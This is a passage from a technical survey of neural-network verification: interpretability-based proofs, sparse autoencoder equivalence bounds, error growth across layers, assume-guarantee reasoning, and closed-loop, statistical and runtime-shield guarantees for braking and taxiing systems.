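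One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the same experiment, linear maps came close to a perfect match only as the model learned the task. But some networks store information in ways that a linear map would miss. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which a vector's direction encodes a symbol and the vector's magnitude encodes the symbol's position.

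Another restriction is that the map must also work on new inputs, which excludes maps that have merely memorised the training inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a powerful map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. Researchers can also report a map's complexity alongside its accuracy, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance the two.

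Linear maps can also give misleading results. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a thought experiment about a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". Suppose someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it affects nothing. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction in the model's internal values that controls the verb. Swapping the combined value then changes the verb, so the test wrongly suggests that the model uses gender to choose it.

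The same effect appeared in a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. The tested algorithm uses a carry, which acts like the wire between the two halves of the 8-bit adder. The sum 27 + 64 has a carry and 18 + 11 has none, so replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searching with rotations had not located a carry that worked this way. Searching with a slightly more flexible linear map did, and swapping that carry changed the answers as predicted.

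But when they removed the part of the model's values that this map used, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing the carry wire from an adder would make every sum with a carry wrong. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the test isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the model doesn't normally add this way.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that the usual criteria did not single out one explanation of a network's behaviour. Several circuits (parts of a network that perform a task on their own) reproduced the behaviour without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, and one algorithm could match several parts of a layer equally well.

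In the task with two pairs, when the inputs are 0 or 1, comparing x1 with x3 and x2 with x4 always leads to the same answer as comparing x1 with x2 and x3 with x4. Checking whether the number of 1s is even also gives that answer, so we can't distinguish these three algorithms by their inputs and outputs alone.

Finding out what a network is really doing requires choosing between the explanations, but proving a property of it does not. Lemmas 1 and 2 establish the property for any S that makes both true, even if a completely different S would also work. But the explanation has to make the proof easier. If a map carries out the algorithm itself, a verifier has to reason about the map as well as the network, so the proof is no simpler. This suggests judging an explanation by how much it shortens a proof.

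### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs.

They then worked out how one of the networks finds the largest number and checked that the others work the same way. Its single attention layer gives each number a weight, and increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the input 12, 40, 7, 39, the number 40 gets about 3.4 times as much weight as 39 and far more than the other two. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights, so it usually outputs the largest. A direct path also carries the last number around the attention layer,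 but this has little effect.

The theorem to be proved is that a network's average accuracy over all inputs is at least b. Each proof consists of a program that calculates b from the weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the program's result never exceeds the true accuracy. Retraining doesn't affect the argument, so only the program has to run again, and the same proofs could be applied to all 151 networks.

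They compared 102 versions of the proof. The table gives average results for some of them.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group similar cases and assume the worst in each | 2 million | 70.2% |
| As above, with simplified attention and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |
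| Group cases, but bound parts of a sum separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

Running every input requires no understanding of the network, but the second proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For example, with the input 10, 20, 50, 30, if the network is right whenever the first two positions hold only 10s, only 20s, or repeats of the 50 or 30, in any order, then it is also right for the mixture of 10 and 20. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million, and the saving grows with the length of the input. For ten numbers there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs, but the second proof would take only about six times as many operations as it does for four numbers.

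The remaining proofs reduce computation further by not checking every combination of three numbers. They use the finding that a number's attention weight depends mainly on its size, so they can check one worst case in place of many small numbers.

The bound then depends heavily on how the proof handles sums. Suppose a score is f + g. In one case, f is 10 and g is within 1 of 0. In the other, f is 0 and g is within 1 of 10. The score is always at least 9, but a proof that takes the lowest f and the lowest g separately gets 0 − 1 = −1, because it combines values from different cases. Moving the average value of g in each case over to f makes f equal to 10 in both cases and leaves g between −1 and 1, so the same method now gives 9. In the table, this kind of regrouping raises the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

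The results support judging explanations by their proofs. Shorter proofs relied on more knowledge of the network. Proofs of similar length that approximated the attention weights by a single pattern tended to give better bounds for networks that fitted the pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general measure of how accurate and simple a mechanistic explanation is.

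However, the shorter proofs lost much of the accuracy, which Gross and colleagues attribute mainly to worst-case assumptions about errors. The table of attention weights is the product of several smaller tables, and one simple pattern in it is about 600 times as strong as the next. But a proof that simplifies each smaller table first has to assume that the small leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing. Multiplying the tables out solves this but takes more computation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors cancel.

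Later work extended the method to transformers that add numbers modulo a fixed value, and to more general operations of the same kind. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), these proofs also gave useful bounds, and more detailed explanations gave better ones. The paper describes writing the proofs by hand as the main obstacle to larger models, and proposes deriving them from a crosscoder, a separate network trained to describe several layers with one shared list of features. AI may make the proofs easier to write, but the leftover errors are harder to deal with, because there may be no short explanation of why they cancel.

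### Replacement networks

Nobody has recovered a complete algorithm from a large language model. Researchers instead train a replacement network, which imitates part of the model but is sparser and more readable. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each word, and every layer adds its results to that list. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the list has 768 entries. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs this list from 24,576 features, only a few of which are active for any one word. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it reconstructs the output of a layer's MLP, the part that processes each word separately. Another language model then labels each feature based on texts that activate it.

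The labels describe the original model only if the replacement behaves like it. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this into a condition that a network verifier can check. A replacement is δ-equivalent to the original on a set H if, for all h in H,

```
sparse autoencoder:  no entry of  h − SAE(h)       exceeds δ in size
transcoder:          no entry of  MLP(h) − TC(h)   exceeds δ in size
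```

δ-equivalence resembles Centaur's execution lemma, but it permits an error of up to δ and applies only to the values in H, while the lemma allows no error and covers all inputs.

H is built from versions of one sentence in which words are replaced with synonyms. Running all the versions through the model gives a set of values for one chosen word at a particular layer. H is the smallest box that contains these values, with a separate range for each of the 768 entries. A verifier calculates a δ that is certain to be large enough, and a search for bad cases gives a lower bound on the δ needed. Each combination of sentence and layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

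The gap was fairly small in GPT-2's first layers. At layer 1, the verifier proved that the sparse autoencoder's error typically stays below 1, but even that bound is about as large as the changes that synonyms cause in GPT-2's own values. In later layers the gap grew so much that Ladner and Althoff doubt whether the features still have a meaningful interpretation. The errors that the search found also grew, so loose bounds from the verifier can't fully explain the growth. Transcoders generally had larger gaps than autoencoders, probably because they have to imitate a calculation rather than reproduce their input.

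They also retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 with a penalty for large errors anywhere in the box. This lowered the verified bound by about 90%. On an ordinary sentence, the number of active features fell from 74 to 14, while the reconstruction became slightly worse. But the typical bound was still about 50, although synonyms usually moved the entries by less than 1. The benefit also depended on the size of the box. In a separate test, Ladner and Althoff gave every entry the same leeway and retrained the autoencoder for each size:

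| Leeway per entry | Verified bound before | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |

For the smallest box, retraining made the bound worse.

A safety auditor would probably look only at the most active features. Of the 20 most active at the original sentence, the verifier could prove for only 2 or 3 that they stay in the top 20 throughout the box, and retraining hardly helped. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changes its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-word substitutions. If the model responds to two sentences differently, a faithful replacement should too.

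The boxes also contain values that no sentence produces. In one example, for Google's Gemma 2 2B, the sentence asks how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight most active features for the word "culture" concern biology. A search inside the box found internal values at which all four had dropped out of the top eight. But the example doesn't include a rewording of the sentence that produces those values, and an attacker would still have to find one.

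Ladner and Althoff built the box for each layer separately, by running sentences through the real model and recording the results. They didn't prove that every point in the box at layer 5 leads to a point in the box at layer 6. The proofs for individual layers therefore don't combine into a proof about the whole of GPT-2, even if δ is small at every layer.

Even a perfect replacement would not yet be a microcode model, because its features come with labels such as "mold growth and health implications", whereas the uop AND comes with a formula that defines its result. A proof can use the replacement's weights but not its labels. The features may also depend on chance. Ladner and Althoff cite research in which sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned different features.

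### Networks with a structure that people chose

Developers can give a network a readable structure from the start instead of interpreting it after training, most directly by writing a program and converting it into weights. In 2023 Lindner and colleagues presented Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. Their examples include sorting a list and checking that brackets match. Like the hand-built adder, such a network has a known meaning at every internal boundary. Its capability is severely limited, however, because it can do only what its program does, and anyone who has the program could run that instead. Researchers use these networks mainly to test interpretability methods, since they already know the correct explanation of how each network works.

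Developers can also train a network on ordinary data while forcing most of its weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code this way in 2025. One model had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It relied mainly on two neurons, one that detected quotation marks and one that distinguished single from double, and an attention head carried the information to the end of the text. For a set of simple tasks, these models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

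These models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. Making the weights sparser also reduces a model's ability if its size stays the same. Larger models improve the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Ladner and Althoff note that methods for tracing circuits in the original model still don't scale to the most capable language models. Gao and colleagues isolate a circuit by replacing all other activity in the network with fixed average values, so a lemma about the full network would also have to bound the effect of the parts they removed.

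A third approach keeps the weights dense but trains the network to match an algorithm written in advance. In 2022 Geiger, Wu and others introduced interchange intervention training, which swaps internal values between two inputs during training and penalises the network if its output differs from the algorithm's. Training assigns a variable to a chosen place in the network, so nobody has to search for it afterwards. If the penalty is zero for all possible swaps, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Training covers only a sample of the swaps, so a verifier would still have to check the rest.

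On all three tasks tested, networks trained this way were more accurate than those trained with the alternative methods. However, someone has to know a suitable algorithm first. In one task, the input is a picture of four handwritten digits, and the digit in the top left corner determines which of the other three is the answer. The algorithm recognises the four digits and then applies this rule. The rule has an exact definition, so a verifier could check the layers that apply it, much as it would check an adder. But the layers that recognise the digits would still have no specification except the labelled pictures.

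## Combining component proofs into a system guarantee

Centaur's lemmas are equations, so engineers can repeatedly replace the hardware with a definition without introducing error. Lemmas about a trained network usually hold only up to some error, which can grow as each block passes its output to the next.

### How errors grow

Suppose a network consists of blocks f₁, f₂ and so on, and someone has a simpler description g of each block. On the same input, a block and its description differ by at most ε. The block also turns a difference of e between two inputs into a difference of at most L·e between its outputs. If the real network's value before block k is x and the description's value is y, then

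```
|f(x) − g(y)|  ≤  |f(x) − f(y)| + |f(y) − g(y)|

e(k)           ≤     L·e(k−1)   +      ε
```

Here e(k) is the error bound after block k, and e(0) is 0. The smallest GPT-2 has twelve blocks. With ε = 0.01, the bounds for a network of that depth are:

| L | After 1 block | After 4 | After 8 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
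| 2 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 2.55 | 40.95 |

The real error may be far below 40.95, but this proof can't rule out an error that large. A δ-equivalence result for a layer could supply ε, but the proof would still need a bound on L. Each transformer block adds its result to its input, so if the added part amplifies differences by at most M, the simplest bound is L = 1 + M, which is never below 1.

### Keeping errors small

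Halving the bound ε on every block only halves the total. With L = 2, a total of 0.12 would require an ε of about 0.00003. Reducing L helps much more. Analysing several blocks together can also help, because the worst cases for consecutive blocks often can't occur together, but this requires a larger calculation.

Rounding can remove the error completely if the correct values are whole numbers and the error is below 0.5. With L = 2, the bound is 0.31 after five blocks and 0.63 after six, so rounding after the fifth block restores the correct values, but rounding after the sixth might not. Rounding again after the tenth block leaves an error of at most 0.03 at the end.

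Each gate in a digital circuit treats any voltage near the high level as a 1 and outputs a clean voltage, which is why lemmas about bits can be exact. The values inside a trained network usually have no such levels. Developers can force a network to round its internal values, as in the verification competition's traffic-sign networks, but a small change to a value near a threshold can then flip the rounded result.

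The final decision, such as whether a car brakes, is often discrete even when the internal values aren't, so a controller can make the right choice from an inaccurate estimate.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

A requirement on a whole vehicle can be exact even though perception has no complete specification. For an automatic braking system, Seshia and colleagues write a formula with this meaning:

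```
always:  if the vehicle is moving,
         its distance from every obstacle is more than Δ
```

Assume-guarantee reasoning divides such a requirement among the components. Engineers prove that one component works if the others satisfy an assumption, then prove that the others satisfy it. Centaur's EXEC proofs, for example, left an assumption about the scheduler to a separate proof.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed this approach for systems that contain neural networks. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use the following rule, where P is the requirement and A the assumption:

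```
1. If A holds, the controller and vehicle satisfy P.
2. The camera and network satisfy A.
   Therefore the whole system satisfies P.
```

In a control loop, the component proofs can depend on each other. The network may give good estimates only while the car is on the road, and the car stays on the road only if the estimates are good. Induction over time avoids circular reasoning, because good estimates so far keep the car on the road until the next picture, so the next estimate is good too.

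### How much error a braking system tolerates

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. Every 0.1 seconds, a network estimates the distance from a camera picture. The controller brakes fully when the estimate is 35 metres or less, and keeps braking until the car stops. The brakes reduce the speed by 8 metres per second every second, and the car must stop at least 2 metres from the obstacle. Its stopping distance is

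v² / (2 × 8) = 400 / 16 = 25 metres,

so braking has to start at least 27 metres away. The car travels 2 metres between pictures, so the camera takes exactly one picture at a distance from 27 to just under 29 metres. The car stops in time if the network's estimate for that picture is at most 35. The obligation on the network is therefore

```
for every scene with an obstacle d metres ahead:
    if 27 ≤ d < 29 then estimate ≤ 35
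```

A network that never overestimates the distance by more than 6 metres satisfies this requirement. The estimate may be wrong by several metres, but the guarantee for the car has no error term because the decision to brake tolerates that inaccuracy. Underestimates only make the car brake too early. To exclude a network that always makes the car brake, engineers could also require an estimate above 35 metres whenever the road is clear for 60 metres.

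The same calculation gives the tolerance at other speeds:

| Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Travel between pictures (m) | Tolerated overestimate (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.25 | 1 | 25.75 |
| 15 | 14.1 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 20 | 25 | 2 | 6 |
| 22 | 30.25 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 39.1 | 2.5 | None |

At 25 metres per second, even perfect estimates can't prevent a crash, so the engineers have to change the controller rather than the network. The proof also assumes good brakes and a dry road. If the car decelerates at only 6 metres per second squared, it needs 33.3 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, which leaves no tolerance.

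### Calculating the assumption automatically

Păsăreanu and colleagues automated this kind of derivation for an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses a picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

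Researchers divided positions and headings into three ranges each and checked that the controller is safe when the network estimates both perfectly. Then they let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and worked backwards from the unsafe states to find which estimates the network must avoid. This gives the weakest assumption about the network that guarantees safety, which a network satisfies exactly when the system is safe with that network.

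For instance, if the aircraft is to the right of the line and heading right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable. The network may output the true state, a central position with a rightward heading, or a position to the right with a straight heading. All three make the controller turn left.

They also calculated assumptions that involve only the estimates, not the true positions. The smallest has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft. When the position is divided into 101 ranges, the assumption has 301 states and the model has 92,709, and the calculation took 82 seconds. They did not prove that TaxiNet satisfies any of these assumptions. A proof would require a mathematical model of the camera and everything it might see.

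### Closed-loop results without a camera

Closed-loop verification follows a network's outputs through the physical system and back to its inputs. Bak and Tran did this for the ACAS Xu networks by dividing the aircraft's states into cells and working backwards from collisions. When the proof failed, they made the cells smaller until they found collisions that occur in the original system, without any rounding.

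An annual competition has compared tools for such problems since 2019. In the 2026 competition, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). One was a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. For five seconds after the car ahead brakes, the controller must keep a distance of at least 10 metres plus the distance its own car travels in 1.4 seconds. Three tools proved that it does, in 0.5 to 3.2 seconds, and the fourth proved a version in which the network reacts continuously.

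Another benchmark uses nine small networks from a vertical relative of ACAS Xu. An aircraft is about 130 feet above another one and descending, and the networks advise the pilot once a second. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. The result depends on how the pilot responds:

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot picks the middle permitted acceleration | Pilot picks the worst permitted acceleration |
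|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | False |
| 25.5 | False | False |
| 28.5 | False | False |

The failures at the two fastest descents say little about the networks. At 25.5 feet per second, the strongest climb the benchmark permits is an acceleration of 10.73 feet per second squared. Starting 129 feet above the other aircraft, the separation after two seconds would be

129 − 2 × 25.5 + ½ × 10.73 × 2² ≈ 99.5 feet.

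No advice could have prevented this violation. Nor is it a near collision, since the aircraft are still more than 20 seconds apart horizontally.

How a network is trained affects how hard it is to verify. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, the tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained to tolerate uncertain inputs. A spacecraft docking benchmark remained unsolved, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear speed limit. All the networks were small, with at most a thousand neurons.

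In a closed loop, the set of possible states can grow at every time step, much as errors grow from block to block. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, join the time steps into one graph so that bound propagation can track how later states depend on earlier ones. Their tool, CLIPPER, handled 10 of 12 instances adapted from the 2025 competition to use fixed time steps. The requirement holds in eight of the instances, and CLIPPER proved it in six of those. No other tool they tested solved an instance that CLIPPER couldn't.

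These controllers receive positions and speeds as exact numbers, whereas the network in the braking example has to work out the distance from a picture. The network's obligation covers every real scene with an obstacle at the given distance. There is still no definition of an obstacle in terms of pixels, but the obligation is much easier to test than "recognise obstacles correctly", because engineers can measure the true distance with another instrument.

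### Using a model of the scene

One reply to this objection is to replace the real world with a program that draws it. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) trained a network to draw what a braking car's camera would see, given the distance to a stopped car and four numbers that vary the picture. They joined this network to the controller, so a verifier could work with a few numbers instead of all possible pictures.

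They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. Simulations found crashes in 3,463 of them. The number of cells they could prove safe depended on how many time steps they analysed together:

| Steps analysed together | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 384 |
| 3 | 2,669 |

The single-step analysis failed even for a distant car that was hardly moving. At 0.3 metres per second, a car moves at most 0.015 metres in one step of 0.05 seconds, but each cell is 0.6 metres long. Because the analysis records only which cells the car might occupy, it has to add the next cell after every step, and the car soon appears to reach the obstacle. Rounding a set outwards to whole cells therefore adds error to the proof, unlike rounding a value to its correct level, which removes error from a running system.

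Analysing three steps together still left 3,868 cells undecided, and longer sequences made the network too large to analyse. Running the controller 5 times a second instead of 20 made it slightly worse but reduced the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%, because the car moved further between roundings.

Akinwande and colleagues later settled 1,116 of the undecided cells. They didn't need to analyse the network for 1,105 of these, because the car slows down a little even without braking, so it is safe wherever the obstacle is further away than the car could coast. The other 2,752 cells remain undecided.

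If the drawing network never produces heavy rain or a car without lights, these proofs don't apply to them.

### Statistical guarantees

Engineers can also estimate from real pictures how often the network makes each kind of error. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet with 11,108 labelled pictures. They replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities. For an aircraft heading straight, the table gives

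| Estimated heading | Pictures | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 0.675 |
| Left | 2,139 | 0.304 |
| Right | 148 | 0.021 |

A program can combine these probabilities with a model of the controller and aircraft. Suppose the aircraft starts on the line, heading straight. In the model, the controller wrongly turns it right with probability 0.266, and then turns it right again, exceeding the permitted angle, with probability 0.037. Multiplying the two gives about a 1% chance of this failure within two steps.

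The table doesn't depend on the size of the network, and engineers can recalculate it after retraining. But it assumes new pictures come from the same distribution as the old ones. The model also treats errors at different steps as independent. If glare causes one wrong estimate, it will probably cause the next one too, so the true risk over several steps could be much higher than calculated.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a separate table for each environmental condition. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) replaces single probabilities with ranges and measures whether the modelling assumptions hold.

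Showing that failures are rare takes many tests. If a network passes n independent tests without a failure, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Even after a perfect score on 11,108 pictures, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 3,700. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure.

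### Monitors and shields

A runtime monitor checks an assumption while the system operates, so nobody has to prove it in advance. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris. Its monitors detected faults that engineers had deliberately introduced. Another monitor checked the distance between an industrial robot and a person.

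For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues used a monitor that looks for patterns of neuron values associated with large errors. It accepted 82.1% of the pictures, and the share of correct headings rose from 70% to 76%. When the monitor rejects a picture, the system takes another, and it gives up after too many rejections. In a model that allows ten attempts, the chance that the monitor rejects all ten pictures is 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million. This again assumes that the rejections are independent, but fog could cause the monitor to reject all ten.

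The automatically calculated assumption can be used as a stricter monitor. If the aircraft stops safely whenever the sequence of estimates violates the assumption, the system is safe with any network. But the monitor doesn't know the aircraft's true position, so it must reject every sequence that could be unsafe from some position. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of a violation approaches 1 as the run gets longer, so the aircraft would eventually stop.

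A shield goes further and replaces a dangerous action with a safe one. In the braking example, let a network control the car's speed, and let the shield maintain the condition

d ≥ v²/16 + 2.

Full braking preserves this condition. In t seconds, the car travels vt − 4t² metres and its speed falls to v − 8t. The distance it then needs is

(v − 8t)²/16 + 2 = v²/16 + 2 − (vt − 4t²),

so the required distance shrinks by exactly as much as the actual distance. The shield lets the network act as long as the condition will still hold at the next check, and otherwise brakes. This proves that the car keeps its distance whatever the network does, and the proof remains valid after retraining.

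The shield still needs a value for d. If a camera network supplies it, engineers again have to prove the obligation about real scenes. With a radar accurate to within 1 metre, they could replace the 2 in the condition with 3 and would not have to prove anything about the pictures, but they would have to show that the radar detects every relevant obstacle. A shield also needs a safe action to fall back on. A car can brake and a taxiing aircraft can stop, but an aircraft in flight has no equally simple option.
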